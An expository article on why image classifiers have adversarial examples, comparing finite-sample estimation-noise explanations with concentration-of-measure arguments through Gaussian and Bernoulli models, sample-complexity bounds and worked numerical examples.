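# Sampling Fluctuations and Concentration of Measure as Explanations of Adversarial Examples

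## What the statistical explanation claims

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a trained classifier get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly. They moved every colour value up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, choosing each sign to increase the network's error. People still see a panda, but the network's label changed.

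Such changes work on almost every input of an undefended network. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 74.5% of new photographs correctly, but only 0.2% when an attacker could change each colour value by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Statistical explanations attribute these failures to chance variation in the finite sample a classifier learns from and to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

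### Samples, populations and two kinds of error

The population is the probability distribution from which both training and test data come. A training sample consists of n labelled inputs drawn from the population, each a list of d numbers. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, d is 3,072. A classifier's standard error is the probability that it misclassifies an unaltered input from the population. Its robust error is the probability that some perturbation of size at most ε makes it misclassify the input.

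Researchers measure that size in two main ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. The gap between them can widen as d grows. For example, a change of 0.03 in each of 3,072 coordinates has an l-infinity norm of only 0.03 but an l2 norm of about 1.66.

If two laboratories each draw 50,000 photographs from the same fixed population, they will get different photographs, so identical training will produce somewhat different classifiers. Sampling fluctuation is the chance difference between a sample and its population. Estimation noise is the part of a classifier's learned parameters that comes from this difference and would vanish with unlimited data.

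### The gap between two boundaries

A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions by label, and its decision boundary is the surface between them. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, treat the dataset as one random sample from a population and compare the boundary learned from it with the "oracle" boundary that the whole population would give. The two almost never coincide. The classifier gives any input that lies between them a different label from the one implied by the oracle boundary.

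If a correctly classified photograph lies close to this gap, a small step into the gap crosses the learned boundary but not the oracle boundary, so the classifier's label changes while the true label stays the same. Sun and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples come from a shortage of training data, and they then tested this conclusion with datasets of increasing size.

Ordinary testing can miss the gap because random test inputs rarely land in it. Stalder and colleagues measure the gap's size near an image by its "adversarial volume", the volume of the region within a fixed distance of the image where a human would keep the original label but the network gives a different one. A region of a given volume may be a compact ball or a thin filament that reaches almost to the image. Random noise seldom hits a filament, but a search that follows the network's gradients can.

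### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The gap argument counts a changed input as an error only if the classifier's label for it differs from the changed input's own true label. Many papers use other definitions. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use into three types. Below, x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, h is the classifier's label and c is the true label.

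- Error region: x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).
- Prediction change: x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- Corrupted instance: x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ c(x).

Diochnos and colleagues compared them on rules that are satisfied only when every feature on a list is present. For example, a smoke alarm should sound whenever there is smoke. If, through a sampling fluctuation, every fire in its training records also involved heat, the learned rule could become "smoke and heat", with heat as an unnecessary condition.

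The alarm correctly sounds when there is both smoke and heat. Removing the heat silences it although there is still smoke, which is an adversarial example under all three definitions. Removing the smoke instead also silences the alarm, this time correctly. This is a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions give different results when the alarm is wrong on the original input, which has smoke but no heat. Adding heat makes the alarm sound, as it should, and this is adversarial only under the prediction-change definition. Removing the smoke leaves the alarm silent, which is now correct, and this is adversarial only under the corrupted-instance definition.

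The definitions can give very different results. Suppose a learned rule has 100 conditions, the true rule has two, and inputs are uniformly random. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker must alter 50 features on average to change the prediction, but never more than three to reach an error. A tester who looked only at changed predictions would therefore wrongly conclude that the rule is robust. The opposite can happen with a perfect classifier. It has no error region, so it has no adversarial examples by the first definition, but it can still have a high robust error by the other two.

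All three definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original input and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Both conditions nearly hold for photographs, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice. The choice matters more in theoretical work, so Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, single out the consistent attack, which changes the model's answer but not the true label. The altered panda is a consistent attack because it still shows a panda. Most papers compute robust error using the corrupted-instance definition, which counts consistent attacks together with changes that alter the true class.

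### Two claims that often run together

The gap argument shows that errors exist, but not that they lie near most inputs, which is the surprising part. Any classifier learned from a finite sample leaves a gap, even one that separates points on a sheet of paper. There, most points lie far from the gap, and no small step from them reaches it. Two different claims explain why errors would lie near most inputs.

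The finite-sample claim is that adversarial vulnerability comes from estimation noise. The learned parameters have small errors in a great many directions, and an attacker can exploit all of these errors together. With enough data, the noise and the vulnerability should both fade.

The concentration claim is geometric. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set of moderate probability, a property called concentration of measure. If the inputs that a classifier gets wrong have moderate total probability, most inputs therefore lie near an error, whatever caused the errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved that, for data spread evenly over a sphere and any classifier with a fixed error rate, the average distance from an input to the nearest error shrinks at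 least as fast as 1/√d as the dimension d grows.

A stronger form of the claim uses the prediction-change definition, so it applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises results showing that if a classifier divides a sphere or a cube into a few sizeable regions, most points lie close to a region other than their own. More data could weaken only the first form of the claim, by shrinking the error region.

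One experiment shows how both claims can be true. Gilmer and colleagues generated points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell the spheres apart. A simple network with quadratic units, trained on one million points, made no errors on 20 million new points, but it still had adversarial examples because its boundary, which should have run between the spheres, cut through them along most axes. The same network trained on 50 million points learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. Here the limited sample produced the errors, and the geometry of the sphere limited how far a typical point could be from an error. A more conventional network with two hidden layers was also trained on 50 million points and still had errors that a search could find, so the amount of data needed depends on the model.

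Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, make a similar separation in a single formula. They ask by how much a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest standard error that any classifier could reach. For the hardest populations in a broad class, and with the best possible learning method, the excess is of the order of

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(ε).

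Here β measures how smoothly the probability of a label varies from input to input (with smoothness assumed equal in all directions), and a larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. The first term comes from estimation and vanishes as n grows. The second depends on the perturbation size and not on n. It would remain even if the population were known exactly, because the best boundary itself passes through places where inputs occur. The second term arises in two dimensions as well as in thousands, so it is not a concentration result, but like concentration, it is an effect of geometry that no amount of data removes.

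The formula also shows how slowly vulnerability might decrease as the dataset grows. With α = β = 1, the first term becomes n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving it takes 64 times as much data in 10 dimensions and 2^51 times as much in 100. These are worst-case rates, and photographs have a lot of structure that could make learning easier. Still, a cause of vulnerability that would disappear with unlimited data may persist with any dataset anyone could collect.

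The concentration claim also has a weakness, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and says it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### How the explanation developed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an input that would make a network give it a chosen label, and they made a leading network label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" with changes too faint to see. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets". Such inputs would be too rare to appear in a test set, but "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so almost every test case would have one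 close to it.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) built a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones but reverses its answer on every rational number. A randomly drawn real number is irrational with probability one, so the standard error is zero, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every input. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had given a mechanism by which training would produce anything so strange.

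Goodfellow and colleagues had already rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every one of d coordinates by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε·m·d. At ε = 0.007, the shift is 0.07m in ten dimensions and about 21.5m in 3,072, although each coordinate still moves by only 0.007. When they traced a network's outputs along such a direction, they found errors over broad continuous stretches.

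This arithmetic is the same whether the weights are distorted by sampling noise or right for the population, so linearity can amplify estimation noise without being evidence for it. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported that averaging twelve networks hardly helped, since attacks with ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits still fooled the ensemble 91.1% of the time. That result is evidence against random quirks of training as the cause, but it is weak evidence for or against sampling fluctuation, because all twelve networks learned from the same sample and averaging could not cancel the errors they shared.

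*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the field as tending to view adversarial examples as aberrations, due either to high dimension or to "statistical fluctuations in the training data". It cites papers by Szegedy, Goodfellow and Gilmer and their colleagues for this view, but they support it only loosely. Szegedy and colleagues found that some perturbations also fooled a network trained on a separate half of the data, and concluded that adversarial examples were "not just the results of overfitting". The other two papers emphasized linearity and geometry.

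Ilyas and colleagues proposed a rival cause, non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label across the whole population but that a small perturbation can reverse. They supported this explanation with experiments in which networks learned from such patterns alone, and they allowed that other causes might also contribute. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists too few training examples and rare errors separately among the existing explanations, and the two are best kept separate.

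### Four predictions

The finite-sample and concentration claims lead to different expectations in four kinds of test.

1. If estimation noise is the cause, robust error should fall as n grows, towards that of the best classifier for the population. "Enough" data has to be judged against d: Vilucchio and colleagues show that in their linear model some vulnerability to consistent attacks survives at any fixed ratio n/d. On the concentration claim, data help only so far as they reduce standard error, and in its any-boundary form they do not help at all.

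2. Raising d while n stays fixed should increase estimation noise, and additional data should offset the damage. Concentration predicts that errors move closer to typical inputs as d rises even when standard error stays the same.

3. Concentration ties robustness to standard error. At a given dimension, a classifier that has reached the geometric limit can become more robust only by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Estimation noise imposes no such limit, and two classifiers with equal standard error could differ widely in robustness.

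4. Two classifiers trained on independent samples have independent estimation noise. A perturbation fitted to the noise in one should therefore trouble the other little more than random noise of the same size. Concentration puts errors near most inputs for both classifiers but gives no reason for those errors to fall in the same places. If perturbations regularly carry over, and the true label has not changed, the likelier cause is something that both samples inherited from the population, such as a non-robust feature.

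## How sampling noise in learned weights makes a classifier fragile

The finite-sample claim holds only if errors too small to hurt standard accuracy still leave a classifier open to attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen in a model simple enough to work out by hand. In this model, a single training example can give almost perfect standard accuracy, while robustness requires a number of examples that grows with the dimension of the data.

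### The two-Gaussian model

Every input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A fixed vector θ of d numbers is the average input of the positive class, and −θ is the average input of the negative class. An input x is its class average plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate:

x = yθ + σg,

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The Euclidean length of θ is √d, as it is when every coordinate is +1 or −1. If σ is well above 1, a single coordinate says little about the label, and a classifier has to pool thousands of them.

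The learner does not know θ and has to estimate it. The simplest way is to multiply each training input by its label, so that all of them point towards θ, and take the average:

w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ = θ + (σ/√n)h,

where h is another vector of standard normal numbers. The term (σ/√n)h is the estimation noise. It halves whenever n quadruples.

The classifier is linear with weights w, and it predicts the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Multiplying this sum by the true label y gives a score that is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

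### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The useful part of the score is the inner product of θ with itself, which equals d, and the rest is random. When σ is well above 1 and n is small, the largest random part is the inner product of the estimation noise in w and the noise in the new input. This is a sum of d products, each as likely to be negative as positive, so most of them cancel and the total is typically about σ²√(d/n). With one training example, this is small compared with d as long as σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues studied this regime, in which the weights can be mostly noise and the classifier still rarely errs.

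An l-infinity attacker can prevent the cancellation by moving every coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Coordinate i then lowers it by ε|wᵢ|, and the whole attack lowers it by

ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attacker does not care whether a weight is large because of θ or because of noise. When noise dominates, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√n, which grows in proportion to d, while the harmless random part grows only as √d.

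This is the linear arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues, plus a reason to expect larger weights than necessary. In their experiment on real data, a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error when each pixel could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That result alone cannot show how much of the weights' l1 norm was noise, but in the two-Gaussian model the noise can be separated exactly from the rest.

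In the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics*, Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) make this separation by multiplying out the score of an attacked input. They identify the product of the estimation noise and the attack as the term that determines whether the attack succeeds. For σ of order d^(1/4) and a fixed ε, this product stays below d only if n is well above some multiple of √d.

### A worked example

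Let d = 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 4. The noise in each coordinate is then four times the signal. Suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.4, a tenth of the noise.

With one training example, w equals θ plus noise with a standard deviation of 4, and about 40% of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier is still very accurate on unaltered inputs. Its mean score is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so a score below zero is about six standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of around one in a billion.

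The l1 norm of w, however, is about 32,900. The attack therefore lowers every score by about 13,200, which brings the mean to −3,200 and causes roughly 97% of inputs to be misclassified. The table gives the same calculation for more examples. The mean score before the attack is about 10,000 in every row.

| Training examples (n) | Standard deviation of the score | l1 norm of w | Drop in score under attack | Robust error at ε = 0.4 |
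|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,650 | 32,900 | 13,200 | 97% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 24,000 | 9,600 | 36% |
| 4 | 890 | 17,900 | 7,200 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 570 | 11,700 | 4,700 | almost 0 |
| unlimited | 400 | 10,000 | 4,000 | almost 0 |

Standard error is negligible in every row, so these classifiers would look the same on an ordinary test set. They differ only in their l1 norm, which falls from 32,900 towards 10,000, the l1 norm of θ.

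When n = 1, the attack lowers the score by 13,200 points, of which about 12,400 come from the estimation noise and only about 800 from θ. A classifier that used θ itself would see its score on the same attacked input fall from about 10,000 to 9,200. It would still classify the input correctly, so the perturbation is a consistent attack. A classifier trained on a different single example would also lose only about 800 points on average, which fits the prediction that attacks on estimation noise should not carry over between independent samples.

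The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. If each coordinate moved up or down by 0.4 at random, the score would typically change by about 165, one-eightieth as much as under the attack.

### How many examples the averaging rule needs

The averaging rule withstands the attack when ε‖w‖₁ is clearly less than d. If noise dominates the weights, this requires 0.8εσ/√n to be less than 1, so n must exceed about 0.64ε²σ². In the example, this threshold is 1.6, which fits the sharp fall in robust error between n = 1 and n = 4 in the table. When σ grows as d^(1/4), the required number of examples grows as √d.

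Schmidt and colleagues proved a bound of this form. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, then with high probability the averaging rule has a robust error of at most 1% once

n ≥ 64ε²√d, for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼.

For smaller ε, one example is enough. At d = 10,000 and ε = ¼, the bound requires 400 examples. The theorem establishes the rate, ε²√d, but its constants are very conservative. At this dimension they limit σ to at most 0.31, and direct calculation shows that a single example would be enough at that noise level. The limit also excludes the worked example, where σ is 4.

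### A limit that holds for every learning method

A better rule than averaging might need less data. Schmidt and colleagues therefore proved a lower bound that covers every possible learning method, linear or not, with unlimited computing power. It assumes that the coordinates of θ are themselves drawn from a standard normal distribution, so that no method can have θ built into it. If

n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d),

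the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that gives every input the same answer has a robust error of ½, so with this little data no method does meaningfully better than ignoring the input. For σ of order d^(1/4), the limit is of order ε²√d/log d, which matches the upper bound except for the factor log d.

The proof looks at the problem from the learner's side. The learner does not know θ and has only the n examples. Let z be their label-weighted average, the same vector that the averaging rule uses as w. By Bayes' rule, once the learner has seen the examples, θ has a normal distribution centred on

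m = n/(σ² + n) · z,

which is called the posterior mean. With few examples and much noise, m is a heavily shrunken version of z. As far as the learner can tell, a new positive input comes from a normal distribution centred on m and a new negative input from an identical one centred on −m. All the evidence about the label lies in the difference between these two centres.

Suppose that no coordinate of m is larger than ε in absolute value. The attacker can subtract m from every positive input and add m to every negative one without changing any coordinate by more than ε. To the learner, both classes now follow the same normal distribution, centred on zero. Any classifier labels part of the space positive and the rest negative. The probability that an attacked positive lands in the negative part and the probability that an attacked negative lands in the positive part add up to 1, so the average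 error over the two classes is ½.

It remains to ask how often m is small enough. Before the examples arrive, each coordinate of m is normal with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)). The expected robust error is therefore at least

½ · P[√(n/(σ² + n)) · maxᵢ|vᵢ| ≤ ε],

where v is a vector of d standard normal numbers. The largest of d such numbers is rarely much above √(2 log d), and this is where the logarithm in the bound comes from.

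The attacker in this proof removes only what can be learned about θ from the sample, and leaves most of θ in place. Someone who knew θ would still classify the attacked inputs correctly when n is much smaller than σ². The attack uses one fixed perturbation per class and works against every method trained on the same sample. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the transfer of adversarial examples between models, but m depends on the sample, so the proof does not cover models trained on independent samples.

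### Fragile averaging and the universal limit are separate claims

The worked example shows that one rule, averaging, is fragile at ε = 0.4 with one training example. The lower bound, which concerns the same model, does not show that other rules are fragile at that ε. With d = 10,000, σ = 4 and n = 1, and with θ drawn as the theorem requires, the lower bound on robust error is practically zero at ε = 0.4, about 6% at ε = 0.9, 34% at ε = 1 and 47% at ε = 1.1.

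Around ε = 1, the difficulty comes from the shortage of data. Someone who knew θ could classify using only the coordinates whose mean is larger than 1, which the attacker cannot erase, and still make almost no mistakes.

Most of the robust error at ε = 0.4 is due to averaging. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives an exact formula for the lowest robust error that any learner can reach in this problem for each n. In the worked example with a normally distributed θ, this minimum is roughly 15%, against about 97% for averaging. The formula also removes the factor log d that separated the two bounds of Schmidt and colleagues, whose proof counted only the cases in which the attacker makes the classes identical.

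The better rule shrinks the same average to the posterior mean m, sets every coordinate of m smaller than ε in magnitude to zero, and moves the others towards zero by ε. Here it keeps about one coordinate in ten. This lowers standard accuracy somewhat, but the remaining weights have the strongest evidence behind them, and the attacker can no longer exploit thousands of small errors. So even in the model built to demonstrate estimation noise, most of the vulnerability at this ε depends on how the learner uses the sample.

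### Binary data and thresholding

Schmidt and colleagues built a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which a suitable classifier does not need the extra data. Every coordinate of θ and of x is +1 or −1. Each coordinate of x equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and the opposite value with probability ½ − τ. A small τ plays the same role as a large σ. One training example again gives good standard accuracy, as long as τ is at least some constant multiple of d^(−1/4).

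With d = 10,000 and τ = 1/8, each coordinate has the correct sign 62.5% of the time. A linear classifier whose weights are a single training input times its label has a mean score of 625 on new inputs, with a standard deviation of about 97, so it hardly ever errs. But its weights are all +1 or −1, which gives them an l1 norm of 10,000, so an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the score by 1,000 and flips practically every answer. If the weights were θ itself, the mean score would be 2,500 and the same attack would flip practically none.

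For linear classifiers, Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound of order ε²d/log d on the number of examples needed for robustness. A linear classifier can resist only perturbations up to about the size of τ, however much data it has. When ε and τ are both of order d^(−1/4), the bound is of order √d/log d, as in the Gaussian model.

A non-linear step before classification can undo the attack. It replaces each coordinate with +1 if the coordinate is zero or more and with −1 otherwise. This leaves unaltered inputs unchanged and restores attacked inputs to their original values, because a change smaller than 1 cannot flip the sign of +1 or −1. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1. No such step removes the need for more data in the Gaussian model, where the lower bound also covers non-linear classifiers. Two populations can therefore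 need the same amount of data for ordinary accuracy but differ by a factor of about √d in the amount needed for robustness.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits in which most pixels are almost fully black or white. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with two fixed filters. One outputs zero for pixel values below ε, which removes small changes to the black background, and the other outputs zero unless the value is above 1 − ε.

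With these filters, the networks needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. Even without adversarial training, a network with the filters came close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. The original network could have learned such filters itself, so the change only reduced its flexibility. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are spread over the whole range.

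Both results agree with the theory, but they are weaker evidence for estimation noise than they may seem. Thresholding removes small changes to nearly binary pixels whatever made the network sensitive to them, so it would help on MNIST under almost any explanation. The null result on CIFAR-10 shows that thresholding depends on binary data, but it does not show whether sampling noise makes CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable. The experiment gives a reason not to generalise from MNIST, on which researchers had evaluated many early defences. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that several of those defences worked because of thresholding. In separate experiments with training sets of different sizes, they found that, on real images, robust accuracy requires more data than standard accuracy.

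### How general the gap is

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether the gap exists in worst-case learning theory, which concerns how many examples are enough for any population. For linear classifiers, it does not. The worst-case number of examples depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) extended the VC dimension to attacked inputs and found that it stays the same for linear classifiers, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough in the worst case with or without an attacker. A gap can appear only for populations on which ordinary learning is much easier than the worst case, as it is in the two-Gaussian model.

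Another open question was whether the gap is peculiar to l-infinity attacks. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, worked out the rate for two Gaussian classes with any noise pattern and a wide range of perturbations, including every lp norm from l1 upwards. Their key quantity, r, is the distance between the two class averages, in units of the noise, after the attacker has pushed them as close together as ε allows. The best possible learner has a robust error above the unavoidable minimum by an amount of order

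e^(−r²/8) · d/n,

up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The standard problem has the same formula, with the distance before the attack in place of r. In this account the attacker makes learning more expensive by shrinking the separation between the classes. For l2 attacks and noise of standard deviation 1, the price is a factor of roughly exp(ε‖θ‖ − ε²/2), where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ. The factor is modest when ε is below 1/‖θ‖, but it can become exponential in d when both ε and ‖θ‖ are large.

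The Gaussian results may not apply to natural images. In those results, the gap comes with an increase in the lowest achievable error, because the attack makes the classes overlap more. People still recognize attacked photographs easily, which suggests that the classes of natural images remain well separated. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) therefore studied populations for which some linear classifier has zero standard error and zero robust error.

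They found an even wider gap between robust and standard error in one case and none in another. The gap is wider when the classes are only just far enough apart for the attack radius. Every learning method then has, on some such population, an expected robust error of at least order d/n, while a common method that places the boundary as far as possible from the training points has a standard error of order 1/n. This holds for every lp norm with p above 1. Many boundaries separate the classes, but only one keeps the full distance from both. To find it, the learner needs enough training points near the edges of the classes, and the number needed grows with d.

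When a linear boundary can separate the classes by a margin γ beyond what the attack requires, the robust error can be bounded without reference to the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an algorithm that attacks each training point in turn and corrects the weights whenever the attack succeeds. Its expected robust error is of order D²/(γ²n), where D is the diameter of the data and n is the number of training points. A large margin thus removes the need for extra data. A linear function of the pixels cannot separate photographs this way, so the result leaves open what happens in deep networks. It does show that high dimension and a finite sample are not enough by themselves to make robust learning need more data than ordinary learning.

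A factor of √d also appears in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), which studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. For l2 attacks, these transformers need only one example to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible standard error, but on the order of √d examples to come equally close to the lowest possible robust error.

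### Fragility that more data does not remove

In the worked example, the averaging rule becomes as robust as possible when n is large, but this depends on all the coordinates of θ having the same size and the same noise. Dan and colleagues simulated a case with d = 50 and ε = 0.1 in which the mean of one coordinate is well above ε and the means of the other 49 are exactly ε. The attacker can remove the signal from those 49 entirely, so the best robust classifier gives them no weight. Averaging still uses them, so its robust error levels off above the minimum as n grows. If the large coordinate has a mean of 1.1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, direct calculation gives averaging a robust error of about 20% with unlimited data, compared with 16% for the best robust classifier.

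Noise that differs between coordinates has a similar effect. The best standard classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its noise variance, so a coordinate with a small mean can still receive a large weight if its variance is very small. The best classifier against l2 attacks adds a constant to every variance before dividing, and this constant rises with ε. Kumano proved that when the noise is unequal, standard training leaves robust error above the optimum by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples. In simulations with 100 dimensions, a ten-layer model with standard training stayed far from the optimum after 40,000 training tasks with 100,000 examples each, while the same model with adversarial training almost reached it.

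Such coordinates are non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. Bhagoji and colleagues drew the same connection for coordinates whose mean is below ε. Both sampling noise and faint signals in the population can therefore make a linear classifier's l1 norm too large, but only the noise goes away as n grows.

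## How much fragility remains when data and dimension grow together

Estimation noise fades when n grows and d stays fixed, but not when d grows in proportion to n. In the second case, which statisticians call the proportional regime, the learner always has the same number of labels, n/d, for each weight it must estimate, so the relative error in the weights stays about the same however large the dataset becomes. Vilucchio and colleagues used this regime to study what separates an adversarial attack from an ordinary mistake caused by too little data.

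### Why exact formulas exist

In the basic model, each input x has d independent normal coordinates with variance 1/d, so its Euclidean length is about 1. The label is the sign of w\*·x, where w\* is a vector of true weights. The learner fits weights w to n labelled inputs and predicts the sign of w·x. The inputs form a single cloud, unlike in the two-Gaussian model, and the true boundary runs through its centre.

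For any learned w, the true score w\*·x and the model's score w·x are jointly normal. The standard error is the probability that their signs differ, which equals arccos(m)/π, where the alignment m is the cosine of the angle between w and w\*.

Although training minimizes a loss that depends on all n × d random numbers in the dataset, m barely varies from one large sample to the next, and its limiting value solves a small set of equations. One way to derive these equations is to use the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which allows the random n-by-d data matrix to be replaced with two random vectors, one with n entries and one with d, without changing the limiting minimum. The new problem depends on w only through a few summary numbers. For models that predict a quantity rather than a class, *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani,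 2020) reduced adversarial training to a problem with five unknowns.

Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, derived such equations for ordinary linear classifiers, and their simulations with d = 1,000 matched the theory almost perfectly. When n/d is large, the standard error is about

- 0.44·d/n for the best possible method,
- 0.50·d/n for the max-margin rule, which places the boundary as far as possible from the training points,
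- 0.24·√(d/n) for ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on long weight vectors.

### Three ways to count errors

Vilucchio and colleagues call a perturbation consistent if it flips the model's prediction and leaves the true score w\*·x exactly unchanged. This is stricter than preserving the label, since an attacker could also move an input towards the true boundary without crossing it. Their consistent measures are therefore lower bounds on the damage that label-preserving attacks can do. They compare robust error with two new measures:

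- Consistent robust error counts an input if the model is already wrong, or if a perturbation of size at most ε that keeps the true score makes it wrong.
- Consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before such a perturbation.

Consistent robust error is the sum of standard error, which measures ordinary mistakes, and consistent boundary error, which measures the additional errors an attacker causes.

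### The part of the weights an attacker can use

Split w into a part parallel to w\* and a part orthogonal to it, w⊥. A consistent perturbation δ satisfies w\*·δ = 0, so the parallel part contributes nothing to the change in the model's score, which is simply w⊥·δ. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε does best to point δ along w⊥ or directly against it, which changes the score by ε‖w⊥‖. A consistent attack therefore exists when

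ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|.

If the attacker may also change the true score, they can use all of w, and the condition becomes ε‖w‖ ≥ |w·x|. For l-infinity attacks, the l1 norm replaces the Euclidean norm, and an attacker who must keep the true score fixed can change w·x by at most ε times the smallest l1 norm of w − cw\* over all scalars c.

If w points in exactly the same direction as w\*, no consistent attack of any size exists. Otherwise, an attacker can change the classifier's output by moving an input along w⊥. Since w\* is the only special direction in this model, w⊥ is entirely estimation noise.

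The model's score has a standard deviation of ‖w‖/√d. The probability that a random input has a consistent l2 attack is therefore

2Φ(ε√d·√(1 − m²)) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The factor √(1 − m²) is small for an accurate classifier, but √d can more than make up for it.

### A worked example with 10,000 dimensions

Let d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, one-twentieth of the length of a typical input. At m = 0.99, the number inside Φ is 0.05 × 100 × 0.141, or about 0.71, and the probability is 52%. The table repeats the calculation for better-aligned classifiers and uses Aubin and colleagues' rates to estimate how many training examples each alignment requires.

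| Alignment (m) | Standard error | Inputs with a consistent attack | Examples needed: best possible method | Examples needed: max-margin | Examples needed: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 52% | 98,000 | 111,000 | 285,000 |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 18% | 310,000 | 351,000 | 2.9 million |
| 0.9999 | 0.45% | 5.6% | 980,000 | 1.1 million | 29 million |

At m = 0.99, about 4.5 of the 52 percentage points come from inputs that the model already misclassified, which the attack would correct. The other 47 points are the consistent boundary error. A random perturbation of the same length would flip only about 1.6% of predictions.

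This perturbation is large, though, compared with the typical distance from an input to the true boundary, which is only about 1/√d, or 0.01. With a perturbation of this size, an attacker free to change the true label would succeed on practically every input, even against a perfect classifier. At m = 0.99, a consistent attacker needs a perturbation about seven times as long as an unrestricted attacker's to reach the same error. In this model, label-preserving attacks can therefore be far more common than ordinary mistakes, but only for perturbations that could also change most true labels.

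If ε and m stay fixed while d grows, the probability of a consistent attack approaches one, so theorists usually shrink ε in proportion to 1/√d to keep the problem from becoming trivial. With n = d and ordinary training, Vilucchio and colleagues found that an l2 perturbation of length about 1/√d flips half the labels. When n/d is large, their formula gives a consistent robust error about 2.7 times the standard error for a perturbation of the same length, so the attack increases the error only by a constant factor.

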